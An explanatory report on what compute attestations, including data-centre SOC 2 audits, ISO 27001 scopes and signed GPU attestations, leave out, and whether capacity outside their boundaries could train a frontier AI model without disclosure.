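# What compute attestations leave out, and whether the omitted capacity could train a frontier AI model undisclosed

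## What a compute attestation is and why its boundary matters

A compute attestation is a signed statement about computing hardware or the work done on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), this hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train models and run them for customers. The amount of computation that goes into a model is a rough guide to what the model can do. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical objects that an inspector can find and count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accordingly lists the amount of a developer's compute, and its division between training and use, among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

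A compute attestation applies only to certain sites, machines, services and dates, which define its system boundary. Chips outside the boundary can train a model just as well as chips inside it, and using them doesn't make the attestation false. Anyone who wants to know whether a company could have trained a frontier model without disclosing it therefore has to check what the boundary includes before relying on the attestation's conclusion.

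### The auditor's report and the chip's report

The word "attestation" has two uses, the older of which comes from accounting. An engagement under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, normally involves three parties. *Three-party relationship*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, describes their roles. The responsible party runs the operation and answers for it. The practitioner, usually an audit firm, gathers evidence and signs a conclusion. The users rely on the report. ICAEW's older sourcebook adds four more elements: a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. The Australian wording of the standard, in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), gives the purpose as raising the confidence of intended users other than the responsible party.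 The criteria matter most, because the auditor measures the subject matter only against them.

DC BLOX's *Type 2 SOC 3* (2025), an audit report in the American format for service companies, has all these parts. DC BLOX runs data centres in five towns in Alabama, Tennessee and South Carolina. Its management signed a claim that its controls, such as badge checks, backups and firewall rules, had worked from August 2024 to July 2025. An auditor tested the claim against published criteria for security and availability and found it fairly stated. The report is intended for the company, its customers, certain business partners and people who know how the controls fit together. The main hardware DC BLOX lists is its own routers, switches and firewalls. The report does not give the number of GPUs in the buildings, which is not an error, because the criteria are about security and availability.

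ICAEW warns that when a company plans to publish a report on its website, the auditor cannot identify all the users in advance, and there is a greater risk that someone will read the report without understanding its purpose. An AI regulator reading a data centre audit is a user the auditor may not have anticipated, and could misunderstand the audit in the same way.

Engineers use "attestation" differently, to mean a cryptographically signed message in which a device describes its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard terms. The device, called the Attester, measures its own firmware and software and signs the result, called Evidence. A Verifier compares this Evidence with reference values, the measurements a sound device should produce. It passes its finding to a Relying Party, who decides whether to trust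 the device. The Relying Party might be a company about to load a secret AI model onto hardware it does not control. Birkholz and colleagues say only that a device that passes is in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

An audit report relies on human judgement about an organisation, often over a whole year, while a chip's report relies on cryptography and covers one device at about one moment. Neither gives a complete count of chips. A thousand chip reports identify at most a thousand chips, and they don't show whether there are others that never sent a report.

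### Four parties and one clean report

Information about a large stock of chips is often split among several companies. One company may own the chips, another may own the building, a third may rent out computing time as a cloud provider, and a fourth, the AI developer, may decide what to run. Some companies fill all four roles.

| Party | What it can usually document | What it usually cannot see |
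|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Purchases, chip models, serial numbers | Work that a lessee runs on the chips |
| Building landlord | Floor space, power supply, entry to the site | The tenant's machines and their use |
| Cloud provider | Chips allocated and hours billed to each customer | The purpose of a job, or the customer's compute elsewhere |
| AI developer | The purpose and size of each job | Little, but it has the most to gain from a flattering account |

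A single service can involve several layers. Flexential, an American data centre company, delivers its European cloud service on hardware in buildings run by another company, Equinix. A cloud provider's own report may also leave out what its customers do. IBM states in an audit report on its SoftLayer cloud that the report does not cover the workloads customers send to the system.

The landlord's position shows most clearly how a good report can fail to cover the point at issue. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* covers 18 buildings in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt in 2023, and the audit firm Schellman gave an opinion without reservations. Digital Realty defines the audited system as five services: suites or cabinets, physical security, heating and cooling, fire protection, and power. The definition excludes its customers' own systems, its subsidiaries and, unless it states otherwise, its joint ventures.

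If a tenant had kept 20,000 GPUs in one of those Frankfurt suites, the auditor would have checked the badge readers, backup batteries and chillers, and would have had no reason to write a different opinion than if the suite had held ordinary web servers. Digital Realty restricts the report to customers, partners, regulators and others with enough knowledge of the service, and warns everyone else not to rely on it, but ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has posted a copy on the public web.

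### What 20,000 GPUs can do

Judging how much such an omission matters requires a few units. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. A GPU-hour is one chip working, or available to work, for one hour.

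No chip sustains its peak through a training run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the work actually achieves. The total is then a simple product:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

If the hypothetical tenant's 20,000 chips were H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would provide 43.2 million GPU-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The tenant could therefore use about six times the threshold amount in a single quarter. This would not by itself put the model at the frontier, because the legal threshold is fixed while frontier training compute, according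 to Ansari, doubles about every six months.

Fleets mix chips of several generations, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak 16-bit speed a little under a third of the H100's, so 30,000 A100s come to slightly fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio changes with the number format, so a count in H100-equivalents means little unless the analyst names the format.

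FLOP totals can also be ambiguous, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration can still be honest, since it counts only the operations that the training method requires, while the larger figure counts everything the hardware did. A verifier who subtracts the declared figure from the chips' capacity will treat the other 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP as unaccounted for, even though the declared run used them.

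### Why the same chips serve every purpose

The tenant might never have used its chips for training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides a developer's compute among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and deployment to customers.

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data. This is the classic large run, and it takes months of planning and hardware reserved for it. Reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, comes later. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Experiments are runs, mostly smaller, in which researchers try out ideas before committing to them. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, whether for paying customers or for the company's own engineers.

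All four consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which GPUs do well. Reinforcement learning also includes inference, because the model has to generate its attempts before anyone can score them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an economic model in which safety research, capability research and customer services compete for the same compute.

The name of a service line (one of the distinct services that a company runs on its hardware, such as rented GPUs or internal research) therefore describes only how the hardware is used now. A company might attest to its "training clusters" and leave out a cluster that serves customers, even though it could switch much of that cluster to training the next month. Some inference sites are unsuited to large pre-training runs because they lack the very fast links between chips that such runs need. But generating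 attempts for reinforcement learning depends less on these links, so those sites may still do a large part of the work on a new model.

People inside the company can generally tell the different uses of its compute apart. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* expects frontier companies to track their compute meticulously, if only to control costs, and sees sorting the uses into categories as the main difficulty. Outsiders have a harder time. A cloud provider may be able to distinguish training from inference, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, and that genuine safety research can also advance capability.

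### Excluded, residual and undeclared capacity

Computing capacity can escape an attestation in three ways.

Excluded capacity is hardware that the verifier knows about but that lies outside the system boundary. For example, IBM's report on SoftLayer covers the physical security of two data centres, in Dallas and Washington, that serve the American federal government, but leaves out other aspects of the service, including the separate management system for federal customers. The report discloses this omission, which may be sensible. To assess excluded capacity, the verifier first compares the boundary with what the company is known to operate and asks how many chips fall outside it.

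Residual capacity is the computing time inside the boundary that remains after the verifier subtracts the uses and idle time it could confirm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this method, compute accounting, as adding up the declared and verified uses and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Over a 30-day month, 20,000 GPUs offer 14.4 million GPU-hours. If the verifier can confirm 11 million hours of work and 1.4 million hours of idleness, 2 million hours remain, which would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the assumptions used above. Failed jobs or poor logs may explain the gap, but to find out, the verifier needs better evidence about what the chips did, not a closer reading of the boundary.

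Undeclared capacity is hardware that nobody has disclosed to the verifier, such as a data hall that a developer rents abroad and that appears on no list the verifier has seen. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names rented capacity in other jurisdictions as a weakness of checks that depend on where chips are or where sellers shipped them. Examining the declared chips will not reveal such a site, so the verifier has to look for other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use. Once the verifier learns of the hall, it becomes excluded capacity until someone brings it inside the boundary.

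Nobody can reduce undeclared capacity to zero. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checking the use of just tens of AI chips would require proof that no one had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming GPUs. Even at larger scales, a small fraction of all AI compute may fall within the margin of error. A sensible claim of coverage therefore includes a size below which the verifier has not looked.

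### Correct and complete

A verifier needs to know whether a compute attestation is correct and whether it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing relevant to its purpose. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to confirm that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed the relevant training runs.

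Even when everyone is honest, an accurate attestation can leave out some of a customer's compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report, twice a year, the total FLOP they supplied to each customer, supported by billing and usage records. An auditor could test such a figure quite well. Yet a customer who rents from three providers and also owns a data centre would appear in three correct reports, none of which would give the customer's total or include the chips it owns. Ansari makes the same point about provider records in general, since each provider's records cover only the compute it supplies and miss hardware on a company's own premises.

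A wider boundary helps with part of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors assess a whole organisation, including the models it uses only internally, rather than a single system, as many audits would. That would bring much of the excluded capacity into view, but the auditor would still depend on knowing what the organisation has. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a system for checking compute between rival states, shows this limit most clearly. When challenged about data centres unknown to the verifier, the draft's author agreed that the problem was very important and upstream of the design, but placed it out of scope and thought the solutions were more political than technical. If the design worked as intended, it could establish what the known chips had done, but the verifier would still have to find out whether there were others.

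## What a data centre audit report covers

In this report, a hosting attestation is an independent auditor's report on a data centre or cloud service. A well-known kind is the SOC 2 report, such as Digital Realty's report on its German buildings. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of examinations designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor checks the controls (rules, routines and safeguards) that a company relies on to keep its promises to customers. The promises always concern security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

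A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a year. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Department of Labor's website, the auditor generally examines a system that provides services, not the whole company. To learn what an audit leaves out, a reader therefore has to find the company's description of that system.

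### The five parts of the report

Digital Realty's report has 104 pages in five sections, and other SOC 2 reports contain much the same material.

The report opens with the auditor's opinion. In March 2024, Schellman concluded that Digital Realty's description presented the system as it existed during 2023, that the controls in the description were well designed, and that they worked. These conclusions apply only to the "Data Center Services system", so the opinion's scope depends on that exact name and the dates. Schellman also cautions that the description serves the common needs of many users and may omit things that matter to one of them. An auditor who finds a serious fault can qualify the opinion, but a narrow system boundary is not in itself a fault.

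The next section is management's assertion, in which the company makes the same three claims about itself. Digital Realty makes them "to the best of our knowledge and belief", which it defines as what its Senior Vice President of Global Operations actually knew on the day. That standard may be adequate for claims about badge readers and generators, but a reader of a statement about an AI developer's compute would want to know whether the named officer would have heard of chips that the research department rents elsewhere.

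The third part, the system description, sets out the boundary across several pages. Digital Realty lists excluded services on page 8 and the 18 addresses on page 10. It excludes customers' systems on page 11, customers' backups on page 13 and customers' data on page 14. Someone who read only the page headed "System Boundaries" would miss most of the exclusions.

The fourth part describes how the auditor tested each control and what it found, usually "No exceptions noted". Schellman questioned staff, watched procedures and inspected records, often for a sample of cases. Before drawing a sample, it tried to obtain a complete list, for example of everyone hired during the year. This step checks the completeness of that list only, so a full list of new employees gives no assurance about the number of machines. Some tests, such as the check of annual recovery exercises, covered only a sample of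 the sites.

The last part is additional information from management, which the auditor has not examined. In Digital Realty's report it takes up nearly half the pages, mostly tables that match the company's controls to other rules, such as American health privacy law. Digital Realty states in these unaudited tables that it has no access to customers' systems or data, but in the audited description it states only that situations in which it has access to customer data are very limited.

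### Who chooses the system

A SOC 2 report uses two sets of criteria. The trust services criteria apply to the company's controls, and the description criteria, also known as DC section 200, apply to the company's description. AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) presents the description criteria as benchmarks for both the company that writes the description and the auditor who evaluates it. The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022 but left both sets of criteria unchanged (EY, 2022).

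The company's management chooses which system to describe and is responsible for the description. The audit firm Linford & Co says the auditor often writes the first draft, which the company then reviews for completeness and accuracy. Linford's summary of DC section 200 has nine items, and the right-hand column below shows how each could help someone looking for compute.

| What management describes | What a reader may learn about compute |
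|---|---|
| The services provided | Which service lines the audit covers |
| The main promises to customers, and what the system needs to keep them | Whether the company has promised any amount of capacity |
| Infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data | The kinds of hardware and the facilities |
| Significant incidents | Failures serious enough to affect the service |
| The trust services criteria that apply, and the controls that meet them | Which controls the auditor tested |
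| Controls that customers must operate | What the company leaves to its customers |
| Controls that suppliers operate | Which parts of the service depend on other companies |
| Criteria that do not apply, and why | Systems that the company does not run |
| Significant changes during the period, in a Type 2 report | A move to another cloud provider, for example |

The third item is the most useful, because infrastructure includes servers, networks and buildings. But Linford's summary includes no requirement for the company to state how much hardware it has. A provider could describe its hardware as GPU servers in two named facilities without disclosing whether it had 500 GPUs or 50,000.

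The company may also be vague for security reasons. According to Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), the AICPA's updated guide accepts wording that avoids detail which could create a security risk. The exact number of valuable chips at a particular address could well count as such detail, so the lack of a total is weak evidence of concealment, even for hardware plainly inside the boundary.

### Suppliers, customers and dates

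Few services run entirely on one company's equipment. The AICPA calls a supplier a subservice organisation if it operates controls that the audited service needs. Management can deal with such a supplier in one of two ways.

Under the carve-out method, the company excludes the supplier's controls from the examination. The accounting firm Schneider Downs says the company must still describe the supplier's service, the types of control it expects the supplier to have, and how it monitors them. The auditor checks whether that monitoring is appropriate but does not test the supplier's controls.

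Under the inclusive method, the description includes the supplier's services and controls. The auditor tests those controls and reports the results with those for the company's own controls, and the supplier's management signs its own assertion. This requires much more cooperation. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for users of compliance software, describes the inclusive method as "not commonly used". A company with several suppliers can include some and carve out the rest.

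Suppose an AI cloud company owns 6,000 GPUs and rents another 4,000 from a larger provider to serve the same customers. If it carves out the provider, its report should disclose that part of the service runs on someone else's machines, and a reader can ask for the provider's own audit report. The two reports may not match, since the provider's could cover different sites or end three months earlier. Schneider Downs recommends considering the inclusive method when a supplier's services are so extensive that leaving them out would make the report less useful. This arguably applies to a company that rents 40 per cent of its chips.

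Neither the inclusive method nor the carve-out method covers compute that the company rents for purposes other than the audited service. If the company rents 10,000 GPUs abroad for its own research, the foreign provider does nothing for the audited service, so it is not a subservice organisation and the report need not name it. A verifier should therefore not treat the list of carved-out suppliers, which includes only those the service depends on, as a complete list of the company's compute suppliers.

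Digital Realty states that no subservice organisation was relevant to its examination. It has suppliers, and Schellman inspected a sample of their contracts and risk assessments, but the company could keep the promises covered by the audit without relying on the suppliers' controls.

Some reports also depend on controls that customers operate. Linford's typical example is a customer deciding which of its staff may use a system and withdrawing access they no longer need. If the customer fails to do this, the service may be insecure even though the provider has done its part. Digital Realty's commitments concern the building, and it can meet them without such controls from its tenants. The tenants still look after their own machines and backups, and keep their own lists of people who may enter.

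An audit report covers a set period as well as a set list of addresses. Schellman signed Digital Realty's report on 19 March 2024, but the period it covers ended on 31 December 2023, so a cluster that arrived in January would fall outside it. IBM issues SOC 2 reports for individual services at least once a year and may add a bridge letter for the time since the last period ended. IBM itself, rather than an auditor, attests in the letter that the controls have continued to work, so the letter carries less weight than the audited report.

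### When an omission is misleading

A description can leave information out without being misleading. According to Linford's summary, it is misleading if it omits or distorts information that may be key to a user's decisions. The intended users want to know about the service described, so how much an omission matters depends on how relevant the missing information is to that service.

Suppose a company rents out GPUs from three data centres and does its own research on 30,000 GPUs in a fourth. Its description for the audit covers the rental service and lists only the three sites. A customer deciding whether to trust the service with its data doesn't need to know about the fourth site, and an auditor who accepts the description has made no mistake. But the report omits what may be the most important hardware for working out what models the company could train.

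The answer changes if the company sends customers' jobs to the fourth site when the other three are full. Customers' data would then go to a building whose controls nobody had tested, and a description that listed only three sites would mislead them. The case is less clear if the research cluster never handles customers' jobs but shares its administrator accounts with the rental service. Someone who stole an account from the research side could then reach customers' machines. The company would have good reason to describe the shared accounts and their controls, but it could do so without disclosing how many GPUs the research cluster had.

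A report can also omit a large tenant because the tenant's terms are unusual. Linford explains that the description should cover what is relevant to most customers, and not necessarily arrangements unique to a few. An AI developer that takes a whole hall on special terms could be such an exception, so the provider might describe its standard service accurately and leave out its largest customer's arrangement.

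### What Digital Realty discloses about its tenants

Digital Realty recommends that customers confirm with their account executive which buildings and services they use, because parts of the description may not apply to them.

The only hardware in the description is what a landlord needs to run a building: servers for the badge system, firewalls, routers, cameras, backup batteries, generators and cooling equipment. The description doesn't include tenants' names, a power figure for any suite, a count of tenants' chips or any information about what tenants compute. Digital Realty treats two of the trust services criteria as inapplicable, partly because it doesn't manage access to its customers' systems.

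One of the availability criteria requires a company to monitor its "current processing capacity" and the use of its system components. An AI cloud might meet this by tracking how busy its GPUs are. Digital Realty meets it with alarms from its building management system and quarterly meetings about availability. Schellman checked the alarm settings, a calendar invitation and the minutes of sampled meetings. Because the evidence for this criterion can vary so much, a reader has to look at the test to find out what "capacity" meant.

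Digital Realty also excludes the connection services it sells to customers, including cross-connects, which are direct cable links to or between customers' equipment. The audit does cover who can log in to the company's own interconnection routers and switches. But a verifier could not tell from the report whether a tenant had linked its suites, which matters because two suites full of GPUs can work as one training cluster only if the links between them are good enough.

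The landlord still has records that would help, and it mentions several of them in passing. Its sales engineers work with each customer on electrical panel loading and on whether the planned hardware suits the cooling. Another team maintains an inventory of cross-connects. Badge systems log who enters each suite. Cameras cover the entrances and exits, and the landlord keeps the recordings for at least 90 days unless local law sets a shorter limit. A verifier with a legal right to these records could calculate an upper bound on the number of chips a suite could power, and perhaps find out when the equipment arrived. The audit report is useful here mainly for showing which records to request.

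A cloud provider's audit covers more of the computing hardware. IBM's description of its cloud infrastructure includes virtual servers, "bare metal" servers (whole physical machines rented to a customer), and an internal system that tracks customers' hardware and services. An auditor could use such a system to count each customer's machines, which Digital Realty's badge records would not allow. The count would not show what the customers ran, and customers' workloads were outside IBM's SoftLayer audit too.

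### Why companies keep the boundary narrow

A SOC 2 report can reasonably have a narrow boundary, because its purpose is to inform customers and business partners about the controls over a service they use. A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud provider wants to know who can read them and what happens if the power fails. Auditing the provider's unrelated research cluster would do little for the hospital and would probably raise the prices it pays.

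Cost also affects when the company sets the scope. Secure Controls Framework's *How is SOC 2 audit scope determined?* bases the scope on the company's commitments to customers, and advises fixing it before the audit begins because later additions cause delay and expense. In *How to Define Your SOC 2 Audit Scope*, CertPro, which sells these audits, tells companies to leave out systems that don't affect customer data, so that the report satisfies large buyers as cost-efficiently as possible.

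This is reasonable advice for protecting customers' data. Applied to an AI developer, it would exclude almost exactly the hardware that matters for undisclosed training, even if no one intended to conceal anything, because an internal research cluster may hold no customer data. A regulator who wants those chips covered will have to ask for a different examination, and either pay for it or make the company pay.

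### Examinations with a wider boundary

The AICPA already offers an entity-level examination, SOC for Cybersecurity. Its overview of the SOC family, *System and Organization Controls*, distinguishes the system-level controls of service companies from the entity-level controls of other organisations. Any organisation can commission SOC for Cybersecurity, and the auditor examines how the whole organisation manages cybersecurity risk, unless management narrows the scope to a particular system, business unit or function.

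The rules on suppliers are also stricter for a SOC for Cybersecurity report than for a SOC 2 report. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, management is responsible for all controls within its cybersecurity programme, including those that a third party performs, and must address them all in its description. In a SOC 2 report, management can exclude a supplier's controls. The SOC for Cybersecurity report is also suitable for general readers, such as investors and analysts, although the auditor may restrict its use.

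An examination of this kind, if its scope had not been narrowed, should cover an AI developer's research clusters and rented machines, which a SOC 2 report on the developer's customer-facing service could leave out. It would therefore be a better starting point for finding excluded capacity. However, its criteria would still be about security, so the report would not have to include the number of chips or what they had trained.

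ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, gives the company more choice over what is audited. The company defines the scope of its management system, which may be the whole organisation or a single office, and a certification body audits the system within that scope. A certificate on a developer's website may therefore cover its customer platform but not its research, and readers need the scope statement to find out.

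One ISO control, in the version that Digital Realty reproduces, requires an organisation to draw up and maintain an inventory of its information assets and processing facilities. Digital Realty records that none of its SOC 2 controls corresponds to it. The company may still keep an inventory outside those controls.

Even a well-kept inventory lists only the assets within one organisation's scope. Digital Realty's inventory would include its badge servers and routers, while a tenant's GPUs would belong in the tenant's own inventory. A verifier who receives an ISO certificate from an AI developer should ask for the scope statement, then the inventory, and check whether the research clusters appear in both.

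## What a chip's signed attestation covers

A verifier who relies on a company's inventory of its GPUs has to trust the company. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report on its own state, can provide better evidence for each entry. Chip makers designed these features for cloud data centres where strangers share machines. They suit a customer checking whether a machine is safe to use better than a verifier checking what a company's machines have been doing.

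### How a chip answers a challenge

In Ansari's description of Nvidia's H100, the manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory. The chip can use these keys to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the firmware file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

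The verifier then sends a challenge containing a nonce, a new random number. The chip combines the nonce with its measurements and signs the result. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the chip must have signed the reply after the verifier sent the challenge. Without a nonce, an operator could resend an old reply from a chip it had since altered or sold.

Finally, the verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its reference values. A genuine chip with outdated firmware would produce a valid signature but fail the comparison.

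Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and users of its data centre GPUs, is a working example. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. That service compares them with Reference Integrity Manifests, files that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

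In the terms of RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's remote attestation (RATS) architecture, the GPU is the Attester, Nvidia's service is the Verifier, and the customer reading the result is the Relying Party. A regulator could also be a Relying Party by reading the reports customers can download, which list their GPUs with the latest integrity results. The regulator would then depend on Nvidia for the chip, the certificate, the reference values and the integrity result.

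### Tying the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

A GPU depends on the server's central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU. Someone who wants to trust the whole server therefore needs evidence from both chips and needs to know that it comes from the same machine.

The security company CENSUS tried to obtain this in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), using early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and Nvidia H100s. Both chips support confidential computing, in which hardware protects programs and data while they are in use, even from the machine's owner. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. On the Intel side, it was a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on part of a physical server.

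The virtual machine first produced a local report, which nobody outside the server could verify. An Intel program running outside the virtual machine turned this report into a signed "quote" that outsiders could check. The quote contained fingerprints of Intel's isolation software, the virtual machine's firmware and the software loaded at start-up. It also had a 64-byte field that the virtual machine could fill with any data.

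Intel had a service for checking the CPU and GPU together, but compatibility problems stopped it from working on Google Cloud at the time. CENSUS joined the two checks by hand, using the free field:

1. The client sent a nonce to the server program in the virtual machine.
2. The server created a new certificate for itself and put the nonce and the certificate's fingerprint into the CPU's quote.
3. The client checked the quote's signature, measurements, nonce and fingerprint.
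4. The client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate.
5. The server checked that the GPU was in confidential mode and ready for work, carried out the GPU attestation with a second nonce, and returned the result over that connection.
6. The client validated the result with Nvidia's service, applied its own policy, and then uploaded its workload.

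The chain depends on the certificate. Without it, someone could pair a valid CPU report from one machine with a valid GPU report from another. The chain also depends on the server's software, because the server, not the client, generated the nonce for the GPU. The client could rely on that step only because the CPU's quote had already attested to the software.

CENSUS found that the main checks worked as expected but had gaps in coverage. The GPU's report included fingerprints of its firmware and its fuse settings, but it did not cover the driver that loaded some of that firmware. A compromised driver could undermine the GPU's protection, so the verifier has to confirm the driver's integrity from the CPU's side.

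CENSUS also had to take some reference values on trust. It rebuilt Intel's quote-signing program from its source code and obtained the same fingerprint as Intel's own copy. It could not do this for Intel's isolation software, or for the virtual machine's firmware, whose source code Google did not publish. CENSUS also found that Intel could, in principle, re-sign an altered quote without breaking the chain of certificates. It considered this unlikely, which might reasonably satisfy a bank renting a few GPUs but not a government checking a rival's data centres under a treaty.

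The study is less informative about training clusters than about single servers. CENSUS reported that the driver and firmware did not yet allow protected direct transfers between GPUs. Ansari likewise treats the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limit of GPU confidential computing, because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips. But Ansari's source for this is older and mentions that Nvidia had suggested adding the support in its next generation, so the limit may not apply to newer chips.

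### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply shows that a particular device was in a particular state at about the time of the challenge, but not what the device was computing. In CENSUS's procedure, the client uploaded its workload after all the checks had passed, so the attestation could not have described it. This order works for a customer, who already knows what it is about to run.

A verifier can't detect undisclosed training from integrity checks, because training a model doesn't change a GPU's firmware. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, each as fast as an H100, and every one passes a daily check for 90 days. The verifier would receive the same 900,000 passes whether the GPUs sat idle or trained a model throughout. At 40 per cent utilisation, that training would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

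More frequent challenges would narrow the gaps in which someone could change the firmware and change it back. They still wouldn't measure the work.

Fleet Intelligence collects figures that could be used to tell the two cases apart, including how busy the GPUs are and how much power they draw. However, Nvidia mentions signing by the chip only for the integrity measurements. The other figures come through software on the customer's own server. They are meant to help owners find faults and idle machines, and owners have no reason to falsify figures for their own use. A company under investigation might have a reason to falsify them.

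A trusted execution environment could in theory measure the training program as well as the firmware. Ansari lists claims that a developer might prove this way without revealing the model or its data, such as that a run stayed below a compute threshold. But Ansari also cites an earlier assessment that detailed verification of workloads was not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data directly. Confidential computing can also prevent a cloud provider from looking inside a suspicious job, though the provider can still see which chips a customer has rented and how much power they use.

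### The enrolment problem

A verifier can challenge only the chips it knows how to reach. Fleet Intelligence, for example, shows the machines where the customer has installed and enrolled its agent.

Suppose Company A and Company B each claim to have 10,000 GPUs. Company A does, but Company B has 12,000 and has enrolled only 10,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs it has | 10,000 | 12,000 |
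| GPUs it has enrolled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Valid replies to the verifier | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of challenges answered correctly | 100% | 100% |
| GPUs in a complete independent register | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Registered GPUs that have not replied | 0 | 2,000 |

Without the register, the verifier sees only the third and fourth rows, which are identical. The replies show that each company has at least 10,000 GPUs. Stronger cryptography would make that minimum more certain but would not show how many GPUs each company has in total. At H100 speed and 40 per cent utilisation, Company B's other 2,000 GPUs could perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, in about 145 days.

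With an independent register of chips, built for instance from the manufacturer's sales records, a verifier can detect unenrolled chips by challenging a small random sample. Company B has enrolled 10,000 of its 12,000 GPUs, so if the verifier picks 20 of them at random from the register, the chance that all 20 are enrolled is about (10,000 ÷ 12,000)^20, or 2.6 per cent. The verifier therefore has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one unenrolled chip. A sample from Company B's own list would reveal none, because that list includes only enrolled chips.

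A missing reply gives the verifier a serial number to ask about, but it doesn't prove concealment, since the chip may have failed, gone into storage or changed hands. The register may also list chips bought through an intermediary under another company's name.

Signed identities also help a verifier avoid counting chips twice. If the owner of 10,000 GPUs and the cloud provider that leases them both report them, a verifier who can compare the identities will count them once. Adding the two companies' totals would give 20,000.

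Some chips are missing from attestations for ordinary technical reasons. Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A company with 6,000 H100s and 4,000 Blackwell GPUs could enrol them all but would get integrity results only for the Blackwells. The CENSUS study shows that H100s can produce signed reports, so the limit comes from the service rather than the hardware.

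Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that no outsider has checked the 100,000 figure and that Nvidia gave no total for the GPUs in use. Nvidia's own cloud fleet alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so the tool can cover only some of the GPUs in use.

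### Could the chip count its own work?

A meter inside the chip might be able to measure training if firmware checks can't. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings below are for the mechanisms closest to attestation.

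| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |
| Proving facts about a workload in a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D | Doubts about large clusters and about resistance to attack |
| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial hardware; requires R&D for use against hostile states | Present features were not built to withstand a state that holds the chip |
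| Checking a chip's location | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Timed challenges are cheap, but large-scale spoofing remains a concern |
| A register of chips | Near-term | Few factories make advanced chips, though secure identification needs more research |

Ansari compares three designs for a meter. The cheapest would use counters already in the H100, which track metrics including FLOP, memory accesses and power. Because Nvidia included these counters for debugging and firmware can reach them, Ansari considers this design the weakest against an operator who wants to falsify the readings.

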